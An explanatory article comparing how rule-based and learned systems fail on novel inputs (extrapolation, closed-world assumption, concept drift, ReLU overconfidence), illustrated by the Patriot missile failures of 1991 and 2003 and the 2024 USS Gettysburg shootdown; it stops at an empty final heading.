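# How knowledge-based and data-driven AI systems fail under novel conditions

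## Two ways of storing knowledge, and what counts as novel

A knowledge-based system follows rules, models or equations that people wrote down explicitly. A data-driven system, also called a learned system, relies on numerical parameters that a computer has fitted to examples. A hybrid system has both hand-written and learned parts, and each part makes some of the decisions. Air-defence batteries, malware detectors, weather forecasting systems and driverless cars all belong to one of these types. All of them eventually encounter a novel condition, which is an input or event that the rule writers did not foresee or that the training data did not contain. How a system then fails depends a good deal on how it stores its knowledge.

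### Rules, equations and parameters

The classic knowledge-based system is the expert system of the 1970s and 1980s, a program that reproduced a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. *AI's Euclid's Elements Moment* (2025) describes its two parts. The knowledge base held facts and rules that "knowledge engineers" had drawn out of human experts, and the inference engine was a general procedure for applying those rules to the facts of a new case. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a rule from medical diagnosis: if a patient has excess bilirubin, then the patient will show high pallor. When a new patient is unusually pale, the engine looks up the rule and proposes excess bilirubin as a possible cause. A rule "fires" when its conditions hold and the engine acts on it. An engine can work from known facts towards conclusions (forward chaining) or from a possible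 conclusion back to the facts that would support it (backward chaining).

The engines were often very simple. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), two leading builders of expert systems, wrote in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that the systems' power came from their knowledge bases and that their reasoning components were weak. They counted models and methods as knowledge, as well as rules of thumb. Their example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory spectra. For the formula C20H43N, the geometry of three-dimensional space alone allowed 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about chemical valence cut that to 14,715,814, heuristics for reading the mass spectrograph to 1,284,792, chemistry from first principles to 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting NMR spectra to one.

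First-principles chemistry is thus part of the knowledge base, as are physical equations in general, because people wrote down the equations of motion or fluid flow and the computer only solves them. Unlike rules of thumb, which summarize cases experts have already met, laws of physics are usually meant to hold for values that nobody has recorded yet. However, the simplifications that make them solvable may not hold for those values.

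The American defence literature calls knowledge-based systems "handcrafted". *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Johnson, 2021), a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides AI into "Handcrafted Knowledge Systems" and machine learning. Following Allen (2020), it describes handcrafted systems as long series of if-then rules. *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI* (Sheth and Thirunarayan, 2021) summarises the history of the field as told by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The first wave was handcrafted knowledge, the second was the data-driven methods that displaced it, and the third brings knowledge back in combination with statistical learning.

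In a learned system no single line of text holds the knowledge. As Fu (1988), in *Truth Maintenance Under Uncertainty*, put it, the knowledge of a rule-based system lies in its rules, while that of a neural network lies in its connections and their weights. Training sets those weights. The developer supplies N examples, each an input x with its correct answer y, together with a formula f that has adjustable parameters, and a loss L that measures how far an output falls from the correct answer. The computer then searches for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

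average loss = (1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The average is taken over the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of situations in the data, so rare situations barely affect it and absent ones have no effect. Outside the examples, f takes whatever value the shape of the formula happens to produce. Johnson describes this as a practical problem for the military, where the data are often classified or do not exist until somebody stages a fleet exercise or a war game to collect them.

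Hybrids try to offset the weaknesses of each family with the strengths of the other. According to *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019), learning needs very large training sets and makes no use of prior knowledge, while symbolic reasoning handles exceptions and noisy data poorly and requires expensive work by experts. Fu built an early hybrid by turning 50 human-written rules for diagnosing jaundice into a network linking 20 clinical attributes to 5 possible diagnoses. A training procedure then used 20 diagnosed cases to adjust the strength of each rule and delete rules that had become too weak to matter. Other hybrids use learning and rules at different stages. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, describes a car in which a learned classifier labels an object in the road as an animal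 and a written rule then makes the car stop.

### A monitor written twice

A made-up example shows how close the two kinds can be. A pump carries a vibration sensor, and all the readings that anyone has recorded, from healthy and faulty pumps alike, lie between 0 and 10. An engineer writes a rule: report a fault if the reading x is above 5. A colleague instead takes the log of past readings, each marked "fault" or "no fault", and fits a curve that gives the probability p of a fault:

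p = 1/(1 + e^-(x-5))

The 5 is a fitted parameter, and so is the coefficient of x, which is 1 and therefore not written. The curve gives 0.5 at a reading of 5, 0.95 at 8, and 0.993 at 10.

One morning the sensor reports 80. The pump may be shaking itself apart, but a broken sensor or a loose cable is at least as likely, and earlier readings don't help the operator tell which. The curve gives 1/(1 + e^-75), which differs from 1 by about 3 × 10⁻³³. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1. The rule also fires. If the operator treats any p above 0.5 as an alarm, the two monitors raise the alarm at the same readings, because p passes 0.5 exactly where x passes 5. The fitted version only adds a probability to the alarm, and that probability is closest to 1 at extreme readings like this one, where there is the least evidence.

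Extrapolation is giving an answer for inputs outside the range on which a system was built or fitted. If the sensor is broken, both monitors have also failed silently, meaning that they gave a wrong output with no sign that anything was wrong. One more line would have caught the problem: if x is below 0 or above 10, report the sensor as suspect and call a technician. Calling the technician is a fallback, the action a system takes when it cannot handle a situation. The check is slightly easier for the colleague with the log to add, since a program could read the lowest and highest values straight from the data. But the fitting procedure does not do this on its own, and either monitor has a range check only if somebody adds one.

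### Five kinds of novelty

The reading of 80 is outside the known range. This kind of novelty is the easiest to define and, for a single sensor, the easiest to test for.

Suppose the monitor also receives the pump's speed. The log contains strong vibration at high speed and weak vibration at low speed, but never strong vibration in a stopped pump. Each of those readings would pass its own range check, but the combination is new. An engineer can draw the permitted region on paper for two inputs, but nobody can draw it for a camera image, which has many thousands of inputs, all of them brightness values within the normal range. Cummings gives the example of a vision system that may fail to label a motorcycle as a motorcycle when it is lying on the ground after an accident, even though the system's training data included motorcycles and roads.

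A third possibility is a new kind of thing. If the monitor can answer only "worn bearing" or "healthy", neither answer is correct for a blocked inlet. Researchers call the task of noticing such cases open-set recognition, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) covers it alongside the three related problems named in its title. In practice, the kinds of novelty can overlap. A broken sensor that reports 80 produces a value outside the range, and the fault is also a kind of event that neither answer describes.

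Sometimes the inputs stay the same but the correct answer changes. If technicians move the pump to a softer mounting, a reading of 7 that used to indicate wear is now normal. P(x) stands for how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) for how the answer depends on the input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studies the setting in which P(x) shifts and P(y|x) stays fixed, which statisticians call covariate shift. The softer mounting alters P(y|x), a change called concept drift if it happens over time. "Distribution shift" is the general term for any difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. If only P(y|x) has changed, inspecting the inputs cannot reveal it, so someone has to open up the pump and compare the monitor's answers with the pump's actual condition.

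Finally, an adversary may choose the input. A saboteur who knows the threshold, for example, keeps the reading at 4.9. Such an input may also be novel in one of the other ways, but an opponent who finds an input the system handles badly will use it every time, whereas accidents produce one only occasionally. Cummings cites researchers who caused a vision algorithm to classify a stop sign as a 45-miles-per-hour speed limit sign by putting four small black and white stickers on it. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) excludes deliberate attacks from its subject and assigns them to "security" or "resilience". That exclusion would remove too much from a comparison of rules with learned models, since an adversary can exploit a fixed threshold in a written rule as well as a fitted one.

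### The closed-world assumption

Much of the trouble with new kinds of things comes from the closed-world assumption. In logic and databases, this is the convention that anything the knowledge base neither states nor implies is false. For example, if a railway timetable lists no train at 3.15, readers assume there isn't one. The convention is harmless as long as the knowledge base is complete. Jensen and colleagues apply the idea more broadly, to the common assumption in computing research that all the conditions a system may encounter are known in advance.

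A rule-based monitor makes the assumption whenever it reports that a pump is "healthy" because no fault rule fired, even though the pump may have a fault that no rule covers. A typical neural network classifier makes the same assumption when it calculates confidences. It computes a score f(k) for each of the K classes it was trained on, then uses the softmax formula to convert the scores to confidences, dividing e^f(k) by the sum of e^f(j) over all K classes j. The confidences always add up to 1, leaving none for "none of these".

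Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured the effect in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They trained a network on handwritten digits and then tested it on other pictures. Its confidence in its top answer averaged 0.991 on new digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters and 0.654 on pictures of clothing, although all ten available answers were wrong for the letters and clothing. If the network had split its confidence evenly over the ten digits, each would have received 0.1.

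### How written knowledge fails

A rule-based system fails most simply when no rule applies. Cummings describes a crash between a driverless shuttle and a tractor-trailer that was slowly backing up to gain room. The truck driver expected the vehicle behind to give way, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not drive in reverse. A missing rule is less serious if the designers made the system stop and call someone by default, because people then learn of the gap, which a default of "no fault found" would hide.

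More often, perhaps, a rule fires when it should not. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that is given a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body and concludes that the car has measles. The rule lacks the condition "the patient is a living thing", which nobody wrote because every earlier patient had been one. The pump rule that fires at 80 has the same defect. Even careful authors may leave out such conditions. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, in Communications of the ACM, recalls the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that experts can sometimes state their rules but cannot state how they tell when a rule is relevant. Many researchers at the time disagreed and thought the systems only needed more rules and facts.

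Adding rules brings a different risk, that of conflict. Two rules may both fire and call for incompatible actions, like contradictory road signs on one post. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules suffice for competent performance in many real tasks. A thousand rules form 499,500 pairs, and many more groups of three. Fu observed that as a knowledge base grows, experts can no longer think through all the interactions.

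A false hidden assumption is harder to find, because every rule may work as its author intended. Fu's example comes from programs modelled on Mycin, an expert system for medical diagnosis. These programs attach a certainty factor to each rule and combine the factors as though the rules were independent pieces of evidence. When two rules depend on each other, the program counts some of the evidence twice and assigns its conclusion a higher certainty than the facts support. Systems built on physical equations are especially vulnerable to this kind of failure. An equation returns a number for almost any input, even where a rule-based system might have no rule that applies, so a neglected force or a drifting clock shows up only as a wrong number.

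Written knowledge makes a failure easier to investigate afterwards. Expert systems could display a trace of the rules that had fired, and an investigator could follow it to the faulty line. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, this is impossible with a neural network because nobody can tell which of its internal connections mattered for a given output.

### How fitted parameters fail

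Jensen and colleagues describe learned systems that are "confidently wrong" and so mislead the people who supervise them. Hein and colleagues proved that this overconfidence follows from the architecture of a large class of neural networks, those built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

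Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the path eventually enters a last region and never leaves it. From there on, each class score rises or falls along a straight line as α grows. The class with the steepest upward slope pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Softmax turns leads into confidence exponentially:

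confidence in the leading class = 1/(1 + Σ e^-(lead over each other class))

As the leads grow, the sum shrinks towards zero and the confidence approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction away from the data, on the mild condition that no two classes have exactly the same slopes. In the pump monitor, the smallest example, the scores are x − 5 for "fault" and 0 for "no fault", so at a reading of 80 the lead is 75.

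Dividing all the scores by a constant only delays the problem, and a rule to reject low-confidence answers is never triggered because the confidence is high. Some learned classifiers do not have this fault. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, in which each score is a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on stored points. Far from all the points, every function approaches zero, so the scores become equal and the confidence falls to 1/K, an even split among the K classes.

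The experiments support the theorem. The researchers took images of random noise and multiplied their pixel values until an ordinarily trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for the digit network, and 8.1, 9.9 and 28.1 for three networks trained on other image collections. However, pixel values have a fixed range, so most of the multiplied images are not valid, and the theorem does not strictly apply to valid ones. When the researchers forced the images back into the valid range, the ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them. Special training on noise images greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

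Kang and colleagues instead found that their networks' outputs moved closer to a single constant as the inputs differed more from the training data. They trained the networks on eight image and text datasets and tested them on data that differed from the training set by varying amounts, which they measured by how easily a small separate model could tell the two apart. The constant, which they call the optimal constant solution, is the answer that gives the lowest average loss when the network ignores the input. For a numerical prediction with squared error, this is the average of the training answers, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each label. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants added at each layer dominate the output, and those constants alone come close to the optimal constant solution.

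The two findings do not contradict each other, because they concern different departures from the data. Hein and colleagues make an input larger without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly rotate it, blur it, add noise or replace photographs with drawings, which weakens the signal. The digit network fits both accounts, since its confidence fell from 0.991 on digits to 0.463 on random noise but stayed far above 0.1. Kang and colleagues report exceptions, including inputs designed by an adversary, and do not claim to know in general when a network's outputs will move towards the constant.

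The pull is useful in some applications. In one experiment the network earned 1 point for a right label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. The best answer without looking at the input is then to abstain, and the network tended to do so on unfamiliar inputs. In forecasting the same pull can be dangerous. A model that estimates how many days a pump has left, fitted on pumps that lasted 200 days on average, may return something near 200 for a design unlike any in its log. Because 200 days looks reasonable, the error is harder to notice than if the model had returned an odd figure such as 80. Learned weather models show a related pull towards the extremes of the past. One proposed remedy is uncertainty estimates, which attach a margin of error to each output.

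Learned systems can also rely on an accidental correlation. Minimising average loss favours any pattern that predicts the answer, whether or not it is related to the cause. If every faulty pump in the log had a new cable with a faint electrical hum, the fitted monitor may well respond to the hum. It would still score well on held-out readings from the same log, because the coincidence holds there too, but it would fail once healthy pumps received new cables, and training it on more readings from the same source would not prevent this.

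Decay over time comes from concept drift, which affects trained networks and written rules in similar ways. A network's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the monitor still treats a 7 as a fault long after the pump has moved to its softer mounting, and so does the written threshold. *AI's Euclid's Elements Moment* makes this complaint about expert systems, which could not refine their knowledge unless somebody reprogrammed them. Fixing the rule requires a person who understands what has changed, while fixing the network requires enough new examples. Systems that keep learning while in use don't have to wait for a repair, but Jensen and colleagues note that some of them "forget" old skills as they acquire new ones and then fail when earlier conditions return.

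### Brittleness, first of rules and then of learning

Engineers call this brittleness, a sharp loss of performance just outside the conditions a system was built for. Its opposite is graceful degradation, a gradual loss as conditions become less familiar. The term "brittleness" became common as a criticism of expert systems. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1983 that such programs were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognise their own limitations. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted him at the start of *CYC*, their plan for a very large base of everyday knowledge. They named the two main limits on large software as its brittleness on unforeseen problems and the labour of building it.

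Researchers proposed two competing remedies for brittleness. One was learning, which John Holland proposed in a 1986 chapter called "Escaping Brittleness". He kept the if-then rules but had the computer generate and revise them. Frey and Slate, who later built a similar system to sort patterns into 26 categories, describe the design as a list of condition-action rules that all apply at once to "messages" about which features are present. By the definitions used here, this design is a learned system made of rules.

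Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted more knowledge instead. They argued that an expert system performs well until it reaches the edge of what it knows, and then its performance drops steeply. People also do worse outside their expertise, but their performance drops less sharply because they can fall back on weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then a comparison with water pipes, and finally switching the thing off and on again. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed writing down the common knowledge that everybody has and nobody states, such as that water flows downhill and that living things get diseases. They estimated that this would take many hundreds of thousands of facts, perhaps a few million. Lenat and his co-authors had already considered learning as an alternative and judged that it would not scale without such a foundation. In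 their 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum called their claim about general knowledge a hypothesis because they had much less evidence for it than for the value of specialised knowledge.

Machine-learning researchers used to call symbolic systems "brittle", according to a footnote in *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024), which cites a 2020 paper by Lohn. Learned systems escaped this criticism for a long time because in theory they would be less brittle, and in practice they did not yet work well enough for anyone to worry about it. By 2021 they did, and *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) held that the brittleness of 1980s expert systems applies equally to systems trained on large amounts of data.

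Cummings made the same case for safety-critical uses. She calls an algorithm brittle if it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She argued that learned vision systems build their results up from edges and patterns, and lack the top-down reasoning a driver uses to infer where lane markings run under snow. She doubted that more data could close this gap, because each new sensor or condition requires more data collection and training. Her evidence is a set of examples, mostly from computer vision before 2021, and does not compare learned systems with systems that use written rules. One example even counts against her argument, because by her account the driverless shuttle lacked a rule.

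## The Patriot air-defence system in 1991 and 2003

Patriot is a mobile missile system that the US Army fielded in 1984 to shoot down aircraft and later adapted to shoot down ballistic missiles. It is a knowledge-based system because its computer classifies targets by criteria that engineers wrote and uses a formula to predict where each target will be next. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its engagement algorithms were too "brittle" for the ambiguous situations in which the Army used them. Critics had used the same word for expert systems.

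### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot radar sends out pulses, and the computer joins the echoes into a track, which gives an object's position, altitude, speed and direction. The computer then classifies the object. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry into the first shootdown, explains that the computer compared an object's flight profile and other characteristics with programmed criteria for hostile missiles. A simplified rule might classify an object as an anti-radiation missile if it is descending towards the battery within a certain range of speeds and has not identified itself as friendly. Such missiles home in on a radar's transmissions, so a battery that recognises one too late may lose its radar.

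Friendly aircraft identify themselves through identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery transmits a coded query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted code, Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that a target is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. A rule that counts silence towards a hostile classification therefore relies on the closed-world assumption that every friendly aircraft will reply.

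Once Patriot has classified a target, it fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting ballistic missiles in a nuclear war. Safeguard worked at the edge of space, where few other objects could be mistaken for a warhead, and its designers could accept a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but this changed with the Gulf War of 1991, because engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for people to control each step. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war.

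### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Late in the evening of 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, a Patriot crew shot down Tornado ZG710, killing its pilot and navigator instantly. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, and had just begun its descent, at 17,938 feet. The Patriot crew was nearby, watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, when their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. The track now met all the criteria for firing, so they fired in self-defence.

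The system's written criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. According to the Ministry of Defence, they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile met them as it started down towards the base. If one type of missile dives fast and steeply and another approaches more slowly at a shallower angle, a single rule broad enough to cover both may also cover a jet descending to land. The inquiry board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

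Broad criteria protect a battery against missiles that its intelligence service did not expect the enemy to have. A designer who worries that no rule will apply tends to write broad rules, and so risks a rule firing when it should not. The board evidently thought that the designers had made the criteria too broad.

The Tornado's IFF system had a fault that neither the ground crew nor the airmen knew about. The ground crew had tested Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and there is evidence that the navigator checked his switches at the proper times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. The airmen had procedures for flying home without IFF, but did not know they needed to use them.

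The board identified several other contributory factors:

- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile.
- Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave too little attention to Iraq's own weapons and to false alarms.
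- The battery was operating by itself. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery, and the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment, which left Mode 4 as the only way to recognise the Tornado. The missing data link may have made the codes harder to obtain.
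- The planners of the return route had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

Accounts differ over how long the crew had. The British summary gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points. A minute would have left the crew some time to reconsider, and the board believed that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified the track as the flight path changed.

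The American and British accounts emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the American Forces Press Service, reported that US Central Command had found no negligence by the crew and said the failure of the Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe) transponder had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. On the same day, Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and named the wide classification criteria alongside the IFF failure and the rules of engagement. The two accounts are compatible, because both include the IFF failure and the British one adds the criteria and rules that made it fatal.

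### The loss of the F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by adding a fallback. They ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which let Patriot remain in automatic mode but prevented it from firing until someone returned a launcher to "ready". According to Hawley, the commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was on a bombing run near Karbala in an F/A-18 when Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, adds that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" shaped like the path of a ballistic missile.

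The tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the F/A-18 and killed White. Either the director did not know which mode the batteries were in, or he forgot under pressure.

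The Tornado's track came from a real aircraft, but the classification rule was too broad. In the F/A-18 case, the measurements themselves were wrong. Tighter criteria for ballistic missiles might not have helped there, since a false track can still meet them. Patriot had a class for ballistic missiles but apparently no reliable way to identify false tracks produced by its own radars, a problem similar to that of a classifier with no "none of these" option.

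More observers did not prevent the error either. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Agreement among three posts is strong confirmation only if their errors are independent. If Ding's account of the ghost tracks is right, a second radar nearby was part of the cause.

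### Two errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed that eight were intercepted, and the ninth probably was too. The batteries did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land, according to a Central Command spokeswoman quoted in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The knowledge engineers had written into the system therefore worked well on the kinds of targets they had in mind.

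Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. Military writers call this fratricide. Ding counts 12 engagements and a rate of 25%, because he includes an incident on 25 March in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, hurting nobody. The lower figure better measures how often Patriot fired at the wrong target, because it did not fire in the F-16 incident.

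The same two losses were a tiny fraction of the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile engaged, so the loss rate was about 0.005%. That percentage is only a rough guide, because some flights went nowhere near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, with some 60 Patriot units deployed. If there were three million and Patriot mistook one in a million for a missile, there would be three false targets alongside the nine real ones. An error rate that would seem negligible on a test range can therefore account for a large share of the shots fired in a war.

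The board thought that Patriot's automatic procedures, displays and software were suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to this war, and that crews needed more control over major actions. It also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had ever had the resolve to fix it. Air-defence units, it found, also shared much less information than people assumed.

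The Army Research Laboratory reached similar conclusions from interviews, inquiry documents and observation of training. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already indicated that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and crews, who were not taught about it in training, continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Testers had assumed that operators would compensate for known classification errors but never tested whether they could. When the Army tested revised software and a new command post in 2006, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent".

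### The missed Scud at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, struck a barracks at Dhahran. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery that should have protected the area, never engaged the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, traced the failure to the way the computer kept time.

To follow a missile, the computer takes its last known position and velocity and predicts where it will appear next. It draws a window around that point, called the range gate, and discards echoes from outside. It treats an object inside the gate as a confirmed Scud. The computer calculates the distance the missile has travelled by multiplying speed by time, so any error in the time moves the gate.

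Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form, just as 1/3 has none in decimal, and the computer had only 24 bits to store it in. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, works out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. The rest is multiplication:

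error per tick = 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

ticks in 100 hours = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

error after 100 hours = 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The auditors calculated how far the gate would move as the hours went by.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
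| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The target lay outside the gate after about 20 hours of continuous operation, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100. The distances in the table imply a missile speed of 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that the audit gives elsewhere for a Scud, the last shift in the table would be nearer 575 metres, which would still put the target far outside the gate.

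Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are slow by the same third of a second, subtraction removes almost all of the error. But to cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, and they had used it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. Either routine would have been harmless if used throughout. With the two mixed, after 100 hours the program could subtract an old-style time of 359,999.66 seconds from a new-style time of 360,001.00 and get 1.34 seconds when the true interval was 1 second. It would then look for the Scud too far along its path.

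Patriot's designers assumed that the system would operate for only a few hours in one place. They expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and to move often to avoid detection. This assumption failed in the Gulf, where Patriot guarded fixed sites around the clock. Running time was in effect an input to the range gate, but the program did not check it, so it gave no warning when a system had run for 100 hours, far longer than anyone had planned for. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have set the clock back to zero.

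On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. Israeli crews had recorded the data from their batteries, which American commanders had declined to do for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. Project officials wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, but did not work out how long a battery could run before it lost its target. At the rate in the Israeli data, the shift would reach 50%, the point at which tracking fails, after 20 hours. On 21 February officials told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate. They did not say how long that was, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to matter. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

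The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but an accurate clock might not have saved the 28 soldiers. Skeel mentions that there were serious doubts at the time about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all.

### Were these failures of people rather than rules?

One could argue that written rules are not really to blame, since somebody could have restarted the computer at Dhahran, the crew that fired on the Tornado could have waited, and the tactical director could have chosen a different order. The official record partly supports this. Most of the contributory factors in the British summary concern orders, training, routes and equipment, and a working transponder would have saved the Tornado despite the broad criteria.

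The objection is weakest for Dhahran, where the mistake was in the program and the crew had no figure for how long the system could safely run. A clearer message from officials might have led the crew to restart the computer in time, but restarting would only have worked around a fault that programmers had already found.

People did decide to fire on the Tornado, but their evidence was a symbol that the classification software had produced, and the silence they checked for was already one of the software's criteria. The rules of engagement then allowed them to fire on anything in that class. A person who relies on a classification to approve it adds very little protection. Hawley warns against laying too much blame on the operators, who did what their training and their branch's culture had taught them. He traces their errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years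 before. Ding doubts that even more experienced crews would have made much difference, given how little time and information they had for overruling the software.

The objection is strongest for the F/A-18, because a human order led to the launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley regards this as hindsight. The order was also dangerous only because an encoded rule made any ready launcher in automatic mode fire at a track classed as a ballistic missile. Changing one setting therefore had the effect of an order to fire, and the system launched the missile without prompting for confirmation.

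Ding compares three general explanations of such accidents. One is that organisations do not prepare their operators. Another is that accidents are inevitable in systems with many fast, interlocking parts, and he accepts that the ghost tracks fit this explanation fairly well. His own is that contractors settled the design early and heard from soldiers only at the end, when changes were too expensive. The known misclassifications and the Dhahran clock are good evidence for this. He acknowledges that his test cannot fully separate the three explanations, because most of the accidents he studies had causes of all three kinds.

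The encoded rules thus contributed to all three failures, though they were not enough on their own to cause the two aircraft shootdowns. Procedures might have caught the errors but mostly did not. In 2003 this was partly because the Army had deliberately taught its crews to trust the software.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

A US Navy investigation released in December 2025 also divided responsibility between equipment and people. It examined an incident on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected in time, and the other missed by one or two aircraft lengths. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the investigators found that the ship's side had misidentified a friendly track as an anti-ship cruise missile, a weapon that Houthi forces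 in Yemen had been firing at American ships.

IFF was again part of the problem. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators on several intermittent faults, including out-of-date IFF displays and IFF data that did not match the tracks from the ship's shared sensor network. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault was not confined to cruisers and that the Navy was fixing the software. The investigators still held the captain responsible and said his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him.

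TWZ's account leaves open whether a program or a sailor first labelled the jets as cruise missiles, so the case is not evidence of an over-broad rule like the one applied to the Tornado. In both cases, though, a missing IFF reply was misleading. The airmen in 2003 did not know that their transponder had failed. The sailors on watch on the Gettysburg did not know that the ship's own IFF system was not working, so they had no reason to discount a missing reply.

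## A military target-recognition model tested from a new angle

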